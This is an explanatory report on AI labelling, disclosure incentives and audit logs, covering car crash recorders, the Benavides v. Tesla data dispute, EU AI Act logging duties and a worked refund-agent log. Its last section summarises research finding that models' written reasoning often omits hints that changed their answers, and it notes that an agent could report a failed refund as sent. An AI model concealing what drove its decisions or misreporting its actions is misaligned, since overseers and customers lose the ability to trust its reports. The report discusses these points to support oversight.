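If people get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may trust unlabelled content more than they should. *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 1,300 people in the US and EU. When some of the AI-generated images had labels, people found false claims more credible if the claims came with human-made images. For example, someone could repost a real photograph of a flood in another town and claim that it shows today's weather. The photograph would correctly have no AI label, and people might be more likely to believe the claim for that reason.

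*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of fact-checking, found a similar effect. Without any warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without a warning. An AI label is a weaker claim than "false", so its side effect may be smaller. But if platforms label only 30% of AI content, people could become more willing to share the other 70%.

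These experiments measured what people said after seeing a few posts, often in an online survey. They can't show how people will respond after seeing labels every day for months, when people might understand the labels better or stop noticing them.

### The cost of being honest

Disclosure can also harm the person who discloses. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma*, covering investment funds and people such as professors, managers and designers. Those who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less than those who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

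People who used AI lost even more trust when somebody else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves. A company therefore has a good reason to disclose its use of AI if it expects to get caught, but is better off keeping quiet if it doesn't. The hidden marks could give more companies a reason to disclose, because a journalist with a free detector could check a company's unlabelled pictures in minutes if the marks had survived.

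## Event logs, from automated cars to AI agents

An event log, also called an audit log, is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and produced on each occasion. Model cards and register entries describe how a system works in general, and a label only discloses that a person is dealing with AI. If a shop's AI system refunds a customer €105 for a coat that cost €140, the log can help her find out why. It might also show that the employee who approves every large refund took four seconds to approve hers, a detail that the shop's general documents would not include.

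The most specific logging rules apply to cars. One reason, according to SAE's engineering guideline *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), is that the driving system could be "the only witness" of a collision when no human is driving.

### Crash records in cars

An event data recorder saves a few seconds of readings when a car crashes hard enough to trigger it. A data storage system for automated driving, or DSSAD, records when the software was in control. US manufacturers must send crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator.

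| Record | What triggers an entry | Main contents | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | A serious impact, or an airbag going off | Speed, braking, throttle position and similar readings | The car |
| DSSAD under UN Regulation 157 | Switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, a serious fault | The event, the reason for it, date and time | The car |
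| US crash report | A crash with automation switched on shortly before or during it | Vehicle, type of automation, injuries, damage, a written account | NHTSA, which publishes most of it |

US law doesn't require cars to have an event data recorder, but any recorder in a light vehicle must meet a federal standard. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) explains how the standard has changed. The 2006 version required readings twice a second for the five seconds before a crash, or ten readings of each item. A 2022 study found that five seconds was often too short to capture what happened at junctions or when a car left the road. In December 2024 NHTSA therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 200 readings of each item. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 44 feet between two of the old readings and about nine feet between two of the new ones.

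Manufacturers asked for more time. A crash can cut a car's power, so the recorder needs enough reserve electricity to move 20 seconds of data into permanent memory. Suppliers said this might require bigger capacitors, new circuit boards and new crash tests. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that recording 20 seconds would take minimal software changes and a little extra memory. NHTSA granted the manufacturers' request in May 2026. The new standard will apply to a quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and to all of them from September 2031, almost 16 years after Congress told NHTSA to set a suitable recording time.

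These recorders don't have to show whether a person or software was driving. Regulation 157, which has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020), covers that question for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorways. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), the version that took effect in January 2023, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. UNECE (2022), the UN body where governments negotiate vehicle rules, discussed extra recorder entries to cover these changes.

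Suppose a car asks its driver to take over at 14:02:05 and crashes at 14:02:07. The DSSAD would show that the driver had about two seconds to respond, but not what the car's sensors had detected. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends also recording sensor information and the car's movements around the time of a collision. TRL, a British transport research company, expects such recorders to also meet standards for retention, secure access and protection against tampering.

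### Reporting crashes to the regulator

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current crash-reporting rules for automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed but needs an attentive driver. The rules apply to a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without that margin, a manufacturer wouldn't have to report a crash in which the system disengaged one second before impact.

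The company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes where a vehicle needs towing, and many crashes with only property damage go into monthly reports. A lawsuit or news story is enough to start the five-day period, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

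NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account. These are some of the items researchers would most want. Without the version, for example, they can't tell whether an update fixed a fault.

She can't calculate crash rates either, because the reports don't include mileage. A company with 50 crashes in 100 million miles has a much lower rate than one with 10 crashes in 5 million, but it looks worse in a list of reports. NHTSA, the regulator, responded to this complaint in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying it designed the reports to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies.

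NHTSA also turned down requests for independent verification and cryptographic audit ledgers, saying that verification would delay reports and add to companies' work. It expects about 9,600 reports a year and looks for missing crashes by checking police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. These checks are better at revealing unreported crashes than wrong entries in reports. NHTSA's data page says that companies had sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the other way round.

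### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S hit a couple standing by their parked truck in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and had looked away to find a dropped phone.

The most important record was a "collision snapshot", which showed what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, trace what happened to it:

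| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Moments after the crash | The car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers, got confirmation, and marked its own copy for deletion |
| About two months later | A police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted |
| Date not established | According to testimony from a manager on the Autopilot team, someone at Tesla probably deleted the copy on the company's central database |
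| Summer 2024 | The plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the two computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which still had them |
| October 2024 | A hacker working for the plaintiffs found the data, and proof that Tesla had received it, within minutes |

The hacker worked from a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's contents. Tesla had proposed switching on the computer itself to see what it held, but he strongly objected. An expert witness explained that switching it on could start software updates and other automatic processes that put the snapshot at risk.

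Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. This is hard to reconcile with the testimony about deletion, unless another copy survived. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

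The two sides disagreed about what the snapshot proved. The car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. Tesla's lawyer said this showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The record established what the cameras had detected and when, but the jury still had to decide who was responsible.

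In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% liable, and the award against the company was $243 million. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict and called the dispute over the data irrelevant. A person familiar with the company's thinking told the reporters that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. Nobody can measure that effect, but the plaintiffs had been preparing to go to trial without the snapshot.

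They got it partly by luck, because the police had kept the computers for five years and an outside hacker knew how to read them. He says Tesla has since tightened access so much that he couldn't extract the data after a similar crash today. A standard event data recorder would not have supplied the missing data, because it isn't required to record what a car's cameras detect.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

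Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and oversee its day-to-day operation.

For most systems, the Article doesn't specify which items to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), by a German engineering association, lists the minimum for these systems:

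- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

The provider of a hiring program has no such list. It could record only each applicant's number and score, or add the model version, the text the program extracted from the CV and any change a recruiter made to the ranking. If the program extracted gibberish from a scanned CV, only the longer record would show it. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which seems to favour the longer record, but a provider could argue otherwise.

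Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the text). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. These duties apply from December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

Six months is probably long enough for a company to notice a fault, but it can be too short for the person harmed. Angulo and the Benavides family filed their federal lawsuit against Tesla five years after the crash. A rejected job applicant might not learn for a year that other women had received strangely low scores, and by then the employer could lawfully have deleted hers. None of the three Articles gives her a right to see the log, though data protection law may let her request the personal data in it.

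### What the draft standard adds

A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives builders more detailed guidance. A log entry can contain a timestamp, a code for the type of event, the component or person it came from, the data and a measure of severity. The draft also lists events that could trigger an entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and their outcomes, signs of bias, and people overriding the system. VDE adds that the section on errors covers what the system did next, such as trying again, telling the user or passing the case to a person.

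The draft leaves the choice of which events to log to a risk assessment. Technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria for logging an event, the precision of the timestamps, and any limits due to storage or privacy. It must also cover how long the organisation keeps data and what the system does if the log runs out of space. An auditor could learn a lot from this documentation, but two providers of similar hiring programs could justify very different logs and both follow the standard.

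Some of this freedom is unavoidable. According to the introduction, developers can't fully know what to log until a system is running. A retailer might discover after launch that customers paste bank details into the chat, or that the system has trouble processing orders containing two currencies. A list fixed beforehand would miss such problems, though a short compulsory minimum would still help investigators.

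Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June 2026 that the standard had reached its final-draft stage but wasn't finished.

### A log for a refund agent

An AI agent can take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as writing text. The refund agent in the opening example probably falls outside the AI Act's logging duties, because refunds aren't on the list of high-risk uses. The shop would still benefit from a log like this one:

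| Field | What to record | Entry for the coat |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | A number shared by all entries in the case; time of each event | Case 58213; 3 November, 14:02:11 |
| Version | The model, its instructions and its permissions | Model 4.1; instructions of 12 October; may pay up to €100 without approval |
| Input | The customer's message and any attachments | "The coat doesn't fit. I'd like my money back." |
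| Sources consulted | Every document or record the agent opened, with its version | Order record; returns policy of 1 August |
| Actions | Each command to another system, and the reply | Deducted a €35 returns fee; requested a payment of €105 |
| Approvals | Who approved what, what they saw, and when | Employee 17 saw only the amount; asked at 14:02:15, approved at 14:02:19 |
| Outcome | Confirmation from the system that carried out the action | The payment service confirmed €105 |
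| Corrections | Complaints, reversals and later payments | None yet |

The problem is in the fourth row. The shop ended its returns fee on 1 October, but the agent read the August policy. Once the shop knows this, it can search for every refund since 1 October that relied on the old policy. If there were 3,000 of them, it would owe customers €105,000. The log also shows a weakness in the approval process, because an employee who sees only the amount can't tell that the fee is wrong.

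The software that runs the agent should write these entries, and the agent shouldn't be able to change them. The outcome should come from the payment service, because an agent could report a refund as sent when the payment had failed. If the agent also deals with a courier's system, both companies should record the same case number so that an investigator can easily match the two logs.

Storage is cheap for text. Suppose the agent produces 100,000 records a day at 8 kilobytes each, enough for roughly 1,300 words, and the shop keeps them for 183 days, or about six months:

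100,000 × 8 kilobytes × 183 = 146.4 million kilobytes, or about 146 gigabytes

That would fit on an ordinary laptop. If each record also included a 2-megabyte photo or screenshot, the total would be more than 36,000 gigabytes. The shop could save space by storing each version of a policy once and putting a reference to it in each record. It would then have to keep old policies for as long as it keeps the records that refer to them.

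### Making changes visible

The shop could quietly edit the log after a complaint. It can make this much harder to hide by using hashes, the short codes that also reveal changes to signed pictures:

1. The software calculates a hash of the first record and copies it into the second.
2. It calculates a hash of the second record, including the copied hash, and puts the result into the third. It continues like this, so each hash depends on all the earlier records.
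3. At a fixed time each day, the shop sends the latest hash to somebody it doesn't control, such as an auditor, who stores it with the date.

If someone later changes €105 to €140 in the coat record, that record's hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An investigator who recalculates the chain will get a final hash that doesn't match the auditor's copy. The auditor doesn't need to see any customer's data for this to work.

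Without the last step, the shop could change one record, recalculate all the later hashes and present a chain with no visible break. An ordinary computer could do this quickly even for 18.3 million records, the total for 183 days. Even with the last step, the shop could alter records made since it last sent a hash, so sending hashes more often leaves fewer records open to tampering.

A hash chain can't show that a record was true when the software wrote it. If the software records the wrong policy version, the chain preserves the mistake. A chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged or restore a deleted file. In the Benavides case, it wouldn't have restored the missing snapshot, but an outside receipt would have shown investigators in 2019 that Tesla had received the snapshot. The plaintiffs found such a confirmation on the car's own computer more than five years later.

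### Keeping less about people

Detailed logs can expose the people they are supposed to protect. A customer might explain that she is returning a coat because she lost weight during chemotherapy, and the log would keep that message for months. Similarly, an anonymous commenter on NHTSA's rule on car data recorders asked for clear limits on who can obtain records of speed, braking and seat-belt use. A group from the engineers' association IEEE warned that outsiders could steal or delete data through a car's diagnostic port, and proposed locking the port with encrypted keys.

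One response is to record less. A UN regulation on event data recorders, available on EUR-Lex, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, the driver's details, and the date and time. This protects drivers' privacy, but investigators then need other evidence to link the readings to a particular crash.

The refund agent needs dates and case numbers, so the shop could instead store customers' messages separately from the rest of the log. The chain would contain a hash of each message combined with a secret random number, so that nobody could guess a message and check the guess against the hash. The shop could then delete the message and the number without breaking the chain. It should delete most messages early but keep everything in a disputed case until the dispute is over.

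### Logs that nobody reads

Reviewing each refund record for one minute would take 208 employees working eight-hour days. The shop could check a random 300 a day instead, but a sample that small would usually miss a fault that affects one refund in 10,000 and so harms ten customers a day. Automatic alerts work better for rare problems that someone has anticipated, such as a fee the shop no longer charges or an approval that took less than five seconds.

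There is little evidence that logging improves outcomes. NHTSA says that reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. That is evidence that someone reads the reports, but it comes from the agency that runs the scheme and doesn't show how many crashes the investigations prevented. For AI agents, there seem to be no published studies that compare similar companies with and without detailed logs, or measure how often a log helps a customer get an error corrected. A retailer could start by reporting how many complaints it received, how many it checked against the log, and how many refunds it changed as a result.

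Customers also depend on the company to search its own log honestly. The shop could reduce this dependence by emailing each customer a receipt with the amount, the policy version and the case number. The customer would then have her own copy of the most important facts and could spot the outdated policy herself.

### Why the agent's own explanation isn't enough

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. The refund agent might write, "The policy requires a €35 fee." This text is worth keeping because it can point investigators towards a mistake. But it may not fully explain the decision, because the model generates it in much the same way as its other text and may leave out something that influenced the result.

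In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The percentages may be different for the newer models that have replaced both, and for tasks such as issuing a refund. But a company that relied only on the written reasoning could easily miss the real cause of an error.

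The other fields in the log allow a better test. With payments switched off, the shop can give the same model the same message and order record 20 times with the August policy and 20 times with the October one. It should repeat the runs because a model's answers can vary. If the fee appears in nearly every run with the August policy and almost none with the October one, the outdated policy was probably the cause. The shop can do this only if it kept the inputs, including the August policy, and can still run the same version of the model.
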